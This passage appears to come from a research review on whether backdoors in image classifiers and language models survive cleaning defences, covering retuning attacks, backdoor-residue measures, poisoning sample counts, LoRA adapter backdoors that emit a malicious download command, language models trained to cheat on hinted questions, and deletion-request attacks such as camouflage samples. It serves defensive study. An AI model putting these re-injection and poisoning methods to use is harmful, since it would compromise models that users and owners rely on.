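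| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% | 92.1% |

Five triggered images restored the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to 100% in all five cleaned networks, while the ASR stayed at 0.2% in the network that never had a backdoor. BadNets is the attack that fine-tuning removes most easily by the usual measure. For Blended, a single triggered image raised the ASR to between 55% and 100%.

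FST had reduced the ASR to 0.7%, the same as in the clean network, so an owner could not tell from the ASR that the backdoor could return. After retuning, the ASR averaged 94%. Clean accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in every case, so an owner who monitored only accuracy would not notice that the backdoor was back.

In their summary, Min and colleagues put the average recovery at about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. These figures seem to pool several architectures and poison ratios, since FST's average in the table is higher.

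The backdoor also came back on harder datasets. After retuning, networks cleaned with FT-SAM, FST or BTI-DBF had an ASR between 46% and 100% on CIFAR-100 and between 38% and 99% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean networks stayed below 3% on both. These tests used more triggered images, from 10 to 35 depending on the attack. On CIFAR-100, the 35 images for SSBA were 1.4% of the number used in the original poisoning, slightly above Min and colleagues' own limit of 1%.

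There were exceptions, although the paper's text describes the recovery as happening with every method. On ResNet-50, a larger network, I-BAU held BadNets to 18% and LC to 24% after retuning. On DenseNet-161, FT-SAM held LC to 12%. When the original poison ratio was only 1%, Blended rose from 0.3% to 0.8% in the ResNet-18 that ANP had cleaned, less than in a clean network under the same treatment. So ordinary cleaning sometimes lasts, but no method's cleaning lasted in every case, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not tell whether it would.

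The results also don't test Sha and colleagues' claim directly, because super-fine-tuning is not among the five methods. FT-SAM, the closest of the five to it, was designed to fix the weaknesses of plain fine-tuning, and judged by ASR alone, it had succeeded before retuning. If large changes to the weights were enough to erase a backdoor, FT-SAM's ASR after retuning should have been much lower than 87%.

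### Exact purification

Exact purification tests whether any network that once had a backdoor is easy to retune, however well it has been cleaned. The defender adds the real trigger to 10% of the cleaning set, keeps the correct labels, and trains the backdoored network on this set for 20 epochs. This directly contradicts the attacker's training, because frogs stamped with the trigger are labeled "frog" and stamped trucks are labeled "truck".

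Across the four attacks, retuning raised the average ASR of the exactly purified networks only from 1.34% to 2.22%. These networks started from the same backdoored weights as the other cleaned networks, so those weights alone cannot explain why the backdoor returned in the others. The result also shows that lasting removal is possible, although exact purification requires the trigger, which real defenders rarely have.

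BTI-DBF uses a similar method with reconstructed triggers instead of real ones, and the average ASR of its networks returned to 92%. Min and colleagues infer that current reconstruction methods recover only part of what the network learned to respond to, so cleaning with a reconstructed trigger stops the original from working but doesn't prevent it from coming back.

Exact purification is not quite the same as having no trace of the backdoor, though, because it teaches the network that the trigger has no bearing on the label. A few contrary examples may not be enough to undo that training. The Blended results fit this reading, since the single triggered image raised the ASR to 8.1% in the never-backdoored network but to only 4.9% in the exactly purified one. But the order is reversed for BadNets and SSBA, and all these differences are small. Low ASR after retuning could therefore mean either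 that the old rule is gone or that a newer rule strongly suppresses it.

### A replication with ten attacks

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group, repeated the test on a wider range of backdoors. Their paper, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, introduces a defence called BI-BAU and uses the Retuning Attack to compare it with existing defences. They report that retuning raises the ASR above 80% in most cases for BTI-DBF, ANP and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), a relative of I-BAU, while clean networks resist the attack.

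Their detailed results are more mixed. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR passed 80% in 24 of the 30 combinations of these three defences with ten attacks. On CIFAR-10, it did so in only 12 of 30, and averaged 51% for ANP, 68% for BTI-DBF and 78% for SAU. A few of the high values also come from models where the cleaning had never worked. For example, Narcissus, an attack that keeps all labels correct, still had an ASR of 97.5% after ANP and before any retuning.

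The largest disagreement with Min and colleagues is over ANP's effect on BadNets. Both groups used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and five triggered images, yet the ASR after retuning was 100% in the 2024 experiment and 3.6% in the 2026 one. A possible reason is that the groups pruned different amounts. ANP reduced clean accuracy by almost four points in the 2026 experiment, compared with 0.3 points in 2024, so it probably removed far more neurons. If so, how long a cleaning lasts may depend as much on how aggressively the defender applies a method as on the choice of method.

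The retuning sets may also have differed. Zhu and colleagues (2026) state that they added clean images equal to 0.02% of the training data, which would be ten images on CIFAR-10. Min and colleagues used nearly a thousand. The 0.02% figure could be a misprint for 2%. If it isn't, triggered images made up a third of the BadNets retuning set instead of one in 200, so the two experiments are not really the same test.

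The replication also tested an idealised cleaning with the real trigger, and the results somewhat weaken the earlier finding. On CIFAR-10 the average ASR after retuning was 10%. Most attacks stayed below 3%, but Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, rose from 2.6% to 70.8%, and ISSBA, whose trigger is sample-specific like SSBA's, rose from zero to 26.1%. Training on the real trigger with correct labels therefore does not guarantee protection against re-injection. The network represents Refool's images much like ordinary photographs, so the backdoor rule may be entangled with normal features and harder to unlearn.

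The group also ran the test on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. After cleaning with CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence for such models, retuning raised the attack success rate of BadNets to 42.7%.

### The path back to the backdoored weights

To explain why exact purification lasts and most cleaning does not, Min and colleagues looked at where each method leaves the weights. Let $W_0$ be the weights of the backdoored network and $W_1$ those of the cleaned one. The straight path between them consists of the networks

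$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The interpolated network is the backdoored network at $t=0$ and the cleaned one at $t=1$. At $t=0.2$, it takes 80% of each weight from the backdoored network and 20% from the cleaned one. Wei and colleagues used the same interpolation to study fine-tuning that had failed to stop the trigger, whereas here the attack success rate (ASR) at $t=1$ is already close to zero.

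At each point, Min and colleagues ran the mixed network on triggered test images and recorded the backdoor error, which is one minus the ASR. They did no training at the intermediate points, so the measurement shows only how the trigger's effect changes as the old weights are mixed back in.

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed along the whole path, but the backdoor error rose from near zero at the backdoored end to near 100% at the cleaned end. Somewhere in between, then, the network passes from a region where the trigger works to one where it doesn't. The trigger failed all the way along the lines from the exactly purified network to the other cleaned networks. All the cleaned networks therefore lie in one connected region and differ in how far inside it they are.

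As the mixture moved from the cleaned network back toward the backdoored one, most networks had regained more than 20% ASR once over half the weight came from the backdoored network. The exactly purified network's ASR was still 2% or less at that point, and it stayed low until more than 80% of the weight came from the backdoored network ($t < 0.2$).

This offers a simple explanation of the Retuning Attack. Five epochs on 1,000 images is only a few dozen weight updates at ordinary batch sizes, so retuning cannot move the weights very far. If it moved them straight back along the path, it would have to undo about half of the change from ordinary cleaning to restore the backdoor, but about four fifths of the change from exact purification. Ordinary cleaning stops soon after the ASR drops, because nothing in its training objective then pushes the weights further. If this explanation is right,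 the ASR shows which side of the boundary a network is on, but not how far it is from the boundary.

The account has some gaps. Retuning need not follow the straight path, because its gradients come from a new set of images and can lead back to a working backdoor by another route. Also, $t$ is a fraction of each network's own distance from $W_0$, so two networks at $t=0.5$ may have moved by different amounts.

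Min and colleagues report notable differences between the paths of BTI-DBF and exact purification in one passage, but call the two curves similar in another. If the curves are similar, distance along the path cannot explain why retuning restored one network to 92% and the other to 2%.

Path-Aware Minimization, a defence built on this idea, provides better evidence. It pushes the weights further from $W_0$ along this path, and it kept the average ASR after retuning to 4.6% in the main setting. This makes it more likely that distance along the path partly causes lasting removal rather than just accompanying it.

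### The backdoor existence coefficient

Retuning and the straight path both reveal a leftover backdoor indirectly, through how the output changes when the weights are changed. Zhu, Liang and Wu instead examined how the cleaned network responds internally to the old trigger. They compute their measure, the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), in three steps.

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons whose activation changes most when the trigger is added to an image. These are the backdoor-related neurons.
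2. Feed triggered images to the backdoored network $A$, the cleaned network $D$ and a clean network $C$, and record the activations of those same neurons in all three. Then compute how similar the activations are between networks, using centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity score that equals 1 for identical patterns. Call the similarity between $D$ and $A$ in layer $l$ $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$, and that between $C$ and $A$ $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$.
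3. Rescale the similarity so that the backdoored network scores 1 and the clean one 0, and average over the $N$ layers:

$$\mathrm{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}.$$

Suppose in some layer the clean network's activations have a similarity of 0.4 to the backdoored network's, and the cleaned network's activations have a similarity of 0.85. Since $S_{A,A}^{(l)}=1$, the layer scores $(0.85-0.4)/(1-0.4)=0.75$. By this measure, the cleaned network has moved only a quarter of the way from backdoored to clean.

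Zhu, Liang and Wu applied the coefficient to CIFAR-10 networks after six defences and found that it stayed well above zero even where the ASR had fallen close to zero. Images of the activations in the last four convolutional layers also showed that the backdoor-related neurons were still active in the cleaned network. They add in their conference slides that a slightly altered trigger makes cleaned networks misclassify again, through much the same activations as the original trigger.

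FST left an average ASR of 2.4%, the second lowest of the six defences, but had a notably high coefficient. Zhu, Liang and Wu attribute this to FST reinitialising the final layer. The earlier layers still detect the trigger largely as before, but the new final layer no longer connects that detection to the attacker's class. Retuning then only has to restore that connection, which fits the jump from 0.7% to 94% that Min and colleagues found for the same method. FT-SAM, I-BAU and SAU, which resemble adversarial training, had lower coefficients.

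Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested whether the coefficient predicts how often later attacks succeed. For each type of backdoor, they compared networks cleaned in different ways, correlating their coefficients with the success rate of an attacker who could read the weights and adjust the trigger. They describe the correlation as strong in most cases and suggest using the coefficient as an indicator of a model's security.

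These correlations are weaker evidence than they sound. There were only six defences, so each correlation rests on about six networks. The attack also succeeded against nearly all of them, with average success rates between 85% and 98% per defence, so there was little variation to predict. Some of the networks were not really cleaned. Neural Cleanse left the ASR of Blended, LF, SSBA and WaNet unchanged, and an untouched network has a coefficient of 1 by definition. Such cases strengthen the correlation without showing that the coefficient can distinguish a good cleaning from a superficial one.

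Part of the cleaned network's similarity to the backdoored one may also be due to their common origin, which a clean network does not share. The cleaned network is made from the backdoored one, so each of its neurons is a slightly altered copy of the neuron in the same position. In a clean network, which is trained separately, the neuron in that position may do something unrelated. Common origin cannot explain all of the similarity, because some defences lower the coefficient to the level of a clean network. Centred kernel alignment also ignores the overall strength of the activations, so a response with the same pattern as the original but a tenth of its strength would still count as fully similar.

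Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the coefficient can fall below zero, meaning that a cleaned network resembles the backdoored one less than a clean network does. They therefore converted it to a scale from 0 to 1, on which a clean network scores 0.12 and the backdoored network 0.88, and used only the last ten convolutional layers. They also ran the Retuning Attack against four of the seven defences they scored, including ANP and SAU, so the two measures can be compared directly for those four.

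For BadNets, the two measures give opposite results. ANP scored 0.62, suggesting that much of the backdoor remained, but the ASR after retuning was only 3.6%. SAU scored 0.17, close to a clean network, but the ASR after retuning was 96.9%. WaNet shows the same reversal. Pruning may explain the ANP result if the surviving neurons still respond to the trigger as before but too few connections remain to carry the response to the output.

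SAU is harder to explain. For five of the seven attacks on which the group computed the coefficient, SAU's networks scored below 0.12, so they looked less backdoored than a clean network. Retuning still brought the ASR on those five attacks to between 45% and 94%. Either the SAU networks keep something that makes the old backdoor easy to relearn and that the coefficient doesn't measure, perhaps because it lies in the earlier layers or in neurons that weren't selected, or a backdoor can return quickly to a network that has kept very little of it.

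## Whether a fast return proves that something was left

A cleaned network that quickly relearns its old backdoor may have kept part of it, so that the attacker only has to repair what the cleaning damaged. But backdoors may be so easy to learn that any network would learn one just as fast.

There is good evidence that backdoors are easy to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which introduced the ABL defence, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tracked a network's error on clean and triggered training images separately for nine attacks. In all nine, the error on triggered images fell much faster during the first few epochs. They attribute this to the attack tying a trigger directly to one class, while an ordinary dataset always contains some hard examples. Attackers also have a reason to choose easily learned triggers, since harder ones would need more poisoned samples.

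A jump in ASR from 0% to 100% within a few epochs therefore has to be compared with a control, a clean network retrained in exactly the same way, before it can count as evidence of a trace.

### A savings ratio

A simple way to express the comparison is to choose an ASR, count the epochs each network needs to reach it, and divide:

$$S=\frac{E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{cleaned}}}.$$

A savings ratio of $S = 1$ means the cleaned network has no head start. In the 2022 BadNets test by Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning gives $S = 7/2 = 3.5$ at a poison ratio of 10%. At 1%, $S$ ranges from $15/6 = 2.5$ to $15/3 = 5$, depending on the defence.

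These ratios are rough because the epochs are whole numbers. A network recorded as needing two epochs passes the mark at some point during the second, and one recorded as needing seven passes it during the seventh, so the true ratio at 10% could be anywhere from $6/2 = 3$ to $7/1 = 7$. At 1%, the lowest ratio consistent with the results is $14/6$, or about 2.3, which is still well above 1.

The Retuning Attack shows only that $S$ is greater than 1, because the clean control never learned the backdoor in the five epochs allowed. The control's failure to learn it is stronger evidence than a ratio of 3.5.

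So the ease of learning backdoors cannot fully explain either result. The cleaned networks had a head start, but a savings ratio does not show where that head start came from. It could come from a remnant of the old rule, or from the cleaning itself, if the extra training or pruning makes a network quicker to learn any new pattern.

### Five poisoned examples in a language model

Fu and Gao made the comparison for LoRA adapters, with a wider set of controls than the image studies. They trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. Each poisoned instruction ended in a fixed code comment, the trigger, and the adapter learned to respond with a shell command that downloads and runs a malicious script.

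They cleaned the adapter by editing its weights instead of fine-tuning it. The adapter's update to each weight matrix is a product, $\Delta W = \beta BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices and $\beta$ is a constant. Fu and Gao ran 12 harmless instructions through the model with and without short suffixes and recorded how the suffixes changed the adapter's output. They then found the main direction $u$ of that change, a vector of length 1, and removed it from $B$:

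$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B.$$

This reduced the ASR for the training trigger from 100% to 0%.

To test whether the backdoor would return, they merged the cleaned adapter into the base model, attached a fresh adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples for four epochs. They repeated this from several other starting points. The two rotated adapters in the table are controls, explained below.

| Starting point | ASR after epoch 1 | ASR after epoch 2 | Loss in epoch 1 |
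|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned adapter | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Base model without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Harmless adapter | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |
| Backdoored adapter, randomly rotated | 0% | 100% | 2.369 |
| Harmless adapter, randomly rotated | 0% | 100% | 2.309 |

In Fu and Gao's test, only the result after the first epoch indicates whether the cleaning left anything behind. One pass over five examples is too little for the base model to learn the backdoor, so a cleaned model that gives the attacker's command after that pass must have kept some of it. By the second epoch, the base model gives the command every time, so a cleaned model would reach an ASR of 100% even if the cleaning had removed everything.

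The savings ratio is only $2/1 = 2$ when counted in epochs, and the rounding problem is severe because an epoch here is at most five weight updates. The loss is a finer measure. If it is the usual average over tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes), a loss of 0.399 corresponds to a typical probability of about 67% for each token of the attacker's reply, and a loss of 2.270 to about 10%.

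Some of the head start may come from memorization of the malicious command itself, though, rather than from a surviving link between the trigger and the command. In ordinary language-model training, the model predicts each token given the earlier tokens of the correct reply, so a model that would never begin the command on its own can still have a low loss if it has memorized how the command continues.

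These tests are also small. The table's figures come from one run with 12 prompts, so 41.7% means five prompts. Fu and Gao repeated the main comparisons with 50 prompts and three random seeds and got similar success rates. The cleaned adapter reached 100% after one epoch. The base model was at 0% after the first epoch and 100% after the second, when the harmless adapter was at 42%. But the larger test used a different cleaned adapter, trained with three triggers and three malicious replies, and its first-epoch loss was 1.649, compared with 2.266 for the base model. The larger test therefore reproduced the head start but not the nearly sixfold gap in loss. For another adapter, whose malicious reply was a phishing text in Chinese, the base model already had an ASR of 25% after one epoch, compared with 100% for the cleaned adapter.

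The result also depends on the choice of control. Fu and Gao trained the harmless adapter on 1,000 clean examples, and the cleaned adapter had also trained on 1,000 ordinary instructions, so the harmless adapter is arguably a closer match to it than the bare base model is. The harmless adapter needed three epochs to reach 100%, which makes the savings ratio 3, instead of 2 with the base model as the control.

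Fu and Gao's evidence is also limited because they cleaned their adapters by projection rather than fine-tuning. They found the same fast return after editing or pruning an adapter's weights in several other ways, with an ASR of at least 91.7% after one epoch in most cases. This shows that a trace can survive a cleaning that brings the ASR to zero, but not whether fine-tuning leaves a similar trace in a language model.

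### Why the direction of the weight change matters

A sceptic could say that the cleaned adapter relearns quickly just because it is a large change to the base model, whatever that change encodes. The rotation control tests this. Fu and Gao multiplied $B$ by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which turns every output of the adapter in a random direction without lengthening or shortening it. Since $Q^{\top}Q = I$,

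$$(Q\Delta W)^{\top}(Q\Delta W) = \Delta W^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,\Delta W = \Delta W^{\top}\Delta W.$$

The rotated change therefore has the same overall size and singular values as the original. But the later layers were trained to use outputs in particular directions, so they cannot use the change after a random rotation.

When Fu and Gao rotated the backdoored adapter, the head start disappeared. The ASR after one epoch was 0%, and the loss was slightly above that of the base model. They also added random noise to the backdoored adapter until it was as large as the harmless one. This more than doubled its size, but the ASR after one epoch was still 100%. The head start thus depends on which directions the adapter uses and has little to do with the adapter's size.

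Rotation also removed the harmless adapter's resistance. Its ASR after two epochs rose from 41.7% to 100%, and its first-epoch loss fell from 3.020 to 2.309, close to that of the base model. Fu and Gao explain this with a first-order approximation. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, taken at the base model's weights. Adding $\Delta W$ changes that loss by about

$$\langle G, \Delta W\rangle = \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,\Delta W_{ij}.$$

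They assume this sum is positive for the harmless adapter because its training favours normal answers over the attacker's command. The model would then start further from what the attacker wants. For a randomly rotated adapter, the sum is zero on average because $Q$ and $-Q$ are equally likely and their effects cancel.

Fu and Gao's most direct evidence for a residue comes from removing the backdoor in stages. In each of six rounds, they removed one more direction on both the input and output sides of the adapter, then repeated the five-example test.

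| Round | Trigger's remaining effect on the adapter's output | ASR after epoch 1 | ASR after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 75.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 41.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 8.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0% | 100% |

The backdoor returned less in the first epoch when less of the trigger's effect remained. The base model and the five examples were the same throughout, so if the fast return only showed that this model learns backdoors easily, the first column of success rates should look like the second. By the sixth round, the projection had also removed about two thirds of $B$, so the adapter was much smaller, but the rotation control makes it unlikely that size explains the trend.

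### The same control for attacks that change only the input

In reactivation at inference, the attacker adjusts the trigger and leaves the weights alone. Success does not prove that part of the backdoor remained, because adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes, can make almost any image classifier fail. The attacker's search for a working trigger may therefore succeed even on a network that never had a backdoor.

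Zhu, Liang and Wu reported in 2024 that their attack raised the ASR on cleaned CIFAR-10 networks above that of the unaltered trigger by an average of 76.9 percentage points with white-box access and 43.0 points with black-box access. They also ran the attack on networks that had never been backdoored to check for ordinary vulnerability.

| Network and dataset | White-box, clean | White-box, cleaned | Black-box, clean | Black-box, cleaned |
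|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |

The advantage shrinks from 76.9 points to 8.9 with white-box access, and from 43.0 to 3.0 with black-box access, when measured against a clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Most of the effect in the main experiment is therefore ordinary adversarial vulnerability, which the network would have had without a backdoor.

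The white-box gap may look smaller than it is, because an attack that already works on 85% of images has little room to improve. It failed on 15% of images with clean networks and 6% with networks cleaned of a backdoor, which is a real difference. The black-box attack had more room to improve, but it failed on about 40% of images with both kinds of network.

The CIFAR-10 averages for cleaned networks also include networks that Neural Cleanse failed to clean and networks treated with NAD, a distillation defence that left an average ASR of 29%. Without these two defences, the cleaned networks average 92.2% under the white-box attack and 58.5% under the black-box attack, so the gap to the clean network narrows to 7.2 and 1.5 points respectively. For three of the six defences (NAD, SAU and FST), the black-box attack worked less often on the cleaned networks than on the clean one.

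The Tiny ImageNet results support the residue explanation much better. The white-box attack's success rate was 31 points higher on cleaned networks than on clean ones, and the black-box attack's was nearly three times as high. This is possibly because Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, which makes it harder to steer every image into the attacker's chosen class with an ordinary adversarial change, so a remnant of the backdoor makes more difference. Zhu, Liang and Wu conclude from the whole comparison that cleaned networks are more fragile than clean ones. Their averages agree with this in all four settings, but the CIFAR-10 results on ResNet-18, which they present most fully, are the weakest evidence for it.

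Min and colleagues had the same problem with an inference-time attack of their own. The first version also fooled the clean network, and they suspected that it was producing something like adversarial examples. They then penalized any effect on an exactly purified network, which stood in for a clean one. With the penalty, the attack still raised the ASR on cleaned networks by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean networks.

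This shows that some input changes work on cleaned networks and not on clean ones, which never had a backdoor. But the penalty selects for these changes, and a similar search might also find changes that work on one clean network and not on another. Ruling that out would require running the penalised search between two clean networks.

### How many poisoned samples a clean model needs

A re-injection test has to use fewer poisoned samples than it takes to backdoor a clean model, which for large language models is a surprisingly small number. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the backdoor worked if the model wrote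 gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

With 250 documents, but not with 100, the backdoor took hold at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger. The number of poisoned samples largely determined the ASR, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

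A re-injection test therefore has to limit triggered samples to an absolute number, measured on a clean model trained in the same way. Min and colleagues instead kept the number below 1% of the triggered samples in the original poisoning, which left only a handful on CIFAR-10. If an attacker had poisoned a language model's training data with 50,000 documents, 1% would be 500. That is twice as many as it took to backdoor a clean model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the backdoor's return would no longer be evidence of a residue.

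The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the type of training. Fu and Gao's base model needed only five, seen twice, far fewer than 250. This is likely because their retraining set contained only poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, and every update in Fu and Gao's test used such data. Without clean examples, the model also wasn't trained to withhold the command when the trigger was absent. The 100% result after two epochs may therefore partly reflect a model that gives the command with or without the trigger, which is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

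Results on large models are hard to interpret without a clean control. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) re-poisoned cleaned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with 10 to 500 samples. After two pruning defences, 50 samples were enough to restore a high ASR, and they infer that pruning had left the backdoor's structure in the weights. However, they compared the cleaned models only with an uncleaned one, and 50 samples might also have been enough to produce a high ASR in a model that never had the backdoor.

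Souly and colleagues' finding also weakens the practical argument about residues. If a few hundred samples can backdoor a clean model of any size, an attacker who can retrain a cleaned model saves at most a few hundred samples by reviving the old backdoor, however large the model is.

### Retraining on unrelated data

Retraining the cleaned model on data unrelated to the backdoor avoids the question of how fast a model that never had the backdoor would learn it. If the old behaviour comes back, the model cannot have learned it from the new data.

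He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this design alongside the usual one in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained language models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example by mentioning that a senior researcher had given that answer. After suppressing the cheating, they retrained the models on either the original cheating data or 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning. They report that supervised fine-tuning often suppresses such behaviour only shallowly and that further training easily brings it back.

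Even this design needs a baseline. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models He and colleagues used, switched to the hinted wrong answer on 26.1% of the questions it otherwise got right, even before it was trained on cheating data. That training raised the rate to 70.3%, and supervised fine-tuning then cut it to 5.9%. If reasoning data brought the rate back to about 26%, the model might only have returned to its original behavior. Only a rate clearly above that would suggest a trace of the cheating data. An artificial trigger that no ordinary model responds to would avoid this complication.

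### A different trigger in the same model

The controls so far compare a cleaned model with a clean one. To find out whether the head start belongs to the old backdoor in particular, one would have to inject a different trigger into the same cleaned model. Let $S_{\text{old}}$ be the savings ratio for the old trigger and $S_{\text{new}}$ the ratio for a trigger the model has never seen, both measured against the same clean model. The part of the head start that is specific to the old trigger is then

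$$R = \frac{S_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{new}}}.$$

In Sha and colleagues' test, the old trigger took seven epochs to learn in the clean network and two in the cleaned one. If a new trigger also takes seven and two, then $R = 1$, and the cleaned network is easier to backdoor in general. If the new trigger takes seven epochs in both networks, then $R = 3.5$, and only the old trigger has a head start. Dividing by the clean network's time corrects for some triggers being easier to learn than others. The test should pair the new trigger with the attacker's class in the first run and a different class in the second, because the cleaned network may have kept a bias towards the attacker's class but nothing about the trigger.

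Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Sha and colleagues, Min and colleagues, and Fu and Gao all re-inject the model's original trigger.

Related work suggests that a new trigger might not be as independent as the design assumes. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), training a Llama model with several backdoors to ignore one trigger also lowered the ASR of the others. Fu and Gao also found signs of a shared mechanism. In an adapter with three different triggers, the changes the triggers caused inside the model pointed in partly similar directions, with cosines of 0.44 to 0.55, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones. They could even use polite phrases such as "thank you" instead of the real triggers to find the direction to remove.

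Xu and colleagues report a contrary result. They planted a second backdoor in an already backdoored search retriever and then trained it out, hoping to remove the attacker's backdoor too. The attacker's backdoor remained, and answers to questions with its trigger were slightly worse at every checkpoint. How much two backdoors share may therefore depend on the model and on how similar the backdoors are.

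If backdoors do share mechanisms, the experiment gives a clear answer only when a cleaned model learns the old trigger quickly and a new one slowly, in which case it must have kept something specific to the old backdoor. If it learns both quickly, the cleaning may have made it more receptive in general, or a shared remnant of the old backdoor may be helping it learn the new one. Telling these apart would require a further control, a model that never had a backdoor but went through the same cleaning. Fu and Gao applied their projection to a harmless adapter, but they measured how much of its normal behaviour was lost, not how quickly it would then learn a backdoor.

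## What access an attacker needs

The Retuning Attack works only for someone who can change the cleaned model's weights. Defenders reply that an attacker with that much power could do anything to the model, whether or not it still holds an old backdoor. That reply loses much of its force if someone with weaker access can also bring the backdoor back. There are roughly five levels of access, from the most power over the cleaned model to the least:

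1. Retraining the weights. The owner's engineers can do this, and so can a contractor who updates the model or an intruder on the server. If the owner publishes the model, anyone can retrain a copy, but the copy harms only the people who download it.
2. Slipping poisoned samples into a user's later fine-tuning. This is open to anyone whose pictures or text end up in the user's data, for example through a website the user collects from or a firm that labels the data.
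3. Reading the weights but altering only inputs. Everyone can do this with a published model. With a private one, it takes an insider or a thief.
4. Sending queries and seeing the outputs. Any customer of an online service can do this.
5. No contact with the cleaned model before the attack itself. The likeliest attacker here is the supplier of the backdoored model, who still has the weights from before the cleaning.

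This order doesn't quite match how hard each kind of access is to get. An outsider who could never access a company's weights may find it easy to get ten pictures into its training data. All five routes also require the old trigger, so the attacker is most likely the person who planted the backdoor or someone working with them.

### Poisoned samples in someone else's fine-tuning

The defenders' reply mostly holds for an attacker who controls the training, since that attacker can easily add the epochs and triggered samples that the old backdoor saves. Needing fewer samples matters more to an attacker who has to smuggle them into another person's dataset, because each extra one is another chance of being caught.

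Min and colleagues point out that people often fine-tune cleaned models further for their own purposes. Their Retuning Attack does not require the attacker to run the training. If the owner of a cleaned network fine-tuned it with the same settings on the same 1,000 images, at most ten of which contain the trigger, the backdoor would return in the same way.

The label-consistent attack is the most worrying case because two triggered images were enough to revive it in all five cleaned ResNet-18 networks. If Min and colleagues gave the two images correct labels, as is usual for this attack, an owner who checked every label would have found nothing wrong.

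The settings favoured the attacker, though. The owner would have to train on the same classes as before, since a new task removes the attacker's class, and use a learning rate high enough to move the weights. The rate need not be very high. Min and colleagues retuned at 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a tenth of the rate for CIFAR-10, and the backdoors still returned, although these tests used more triggered images.

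A larger fine-tuning set might dilute a handful of triggered images less effectively than expected. Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models suggest this, because the number of poisoned samples mattered much more than their share of the data. Min and colleagues did not simulate an owner with their own dataset and purpose, so their results make this route plausible but don't show how often it would succeed.

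### Deletion requests

An attacker who contributed training data can also change a model's weights by asking for some of that data to be deleted. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their records erased, and machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of those records from a trained model.

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) describes an attack on services that train models on their customers' data. The attacker uploads backdoor samples, which carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and "camouflage" samples, which carry the trigger and the correct label. Training on the camouflage samples makes the model ignore the trigger, so the ASR stays low and scanners find nothing suspicious. When the service deletes the camouflage samples at the attacker's request, the ASR rises to nearly 100%.

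Correct labels alone sometimes failed to hide the backdoor or to let it return properly. Huang and colleagues therefore adjusted the camouflage images using influence functions, which estimate how a small change to a training sample would change the trained model. They computed these estimates on a substitute model trained on public data, so the attacker does not need to see the real model.

The attack works even if the service deletes the data perfectly, because the remaining data is an ordinary poisoned dataset and training on it produces an ordinary backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested the attack against SISA, a method that splits the training data into parts and retrains only the parts affected by a request, and against approximate methods that edit the weights directly.

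The camouflage also made the backdoor last longer in services that keep training on new data, where a plain backdoor fades as clean data accumulates. Huang and colleagues report that the camouflaged backdoor lasted about four times as long when poisoned samples made up 2% of the training data.

A deletion request for camouflage samples could still look suspicious, since every image in it carries the trigger. The attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) avoids this by requesting the deletion of only unaltered images. The attacker first adds a nearly invisible trigger to some images of the target class and some images of other classes, leaving all the labels correct. Because these examples conflict, the model links the trigger only weakly to the target class. The attacker then asks the service to forget unaltered images from the other classes, which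 breaks the competing links and leaves the link to the target class in place.

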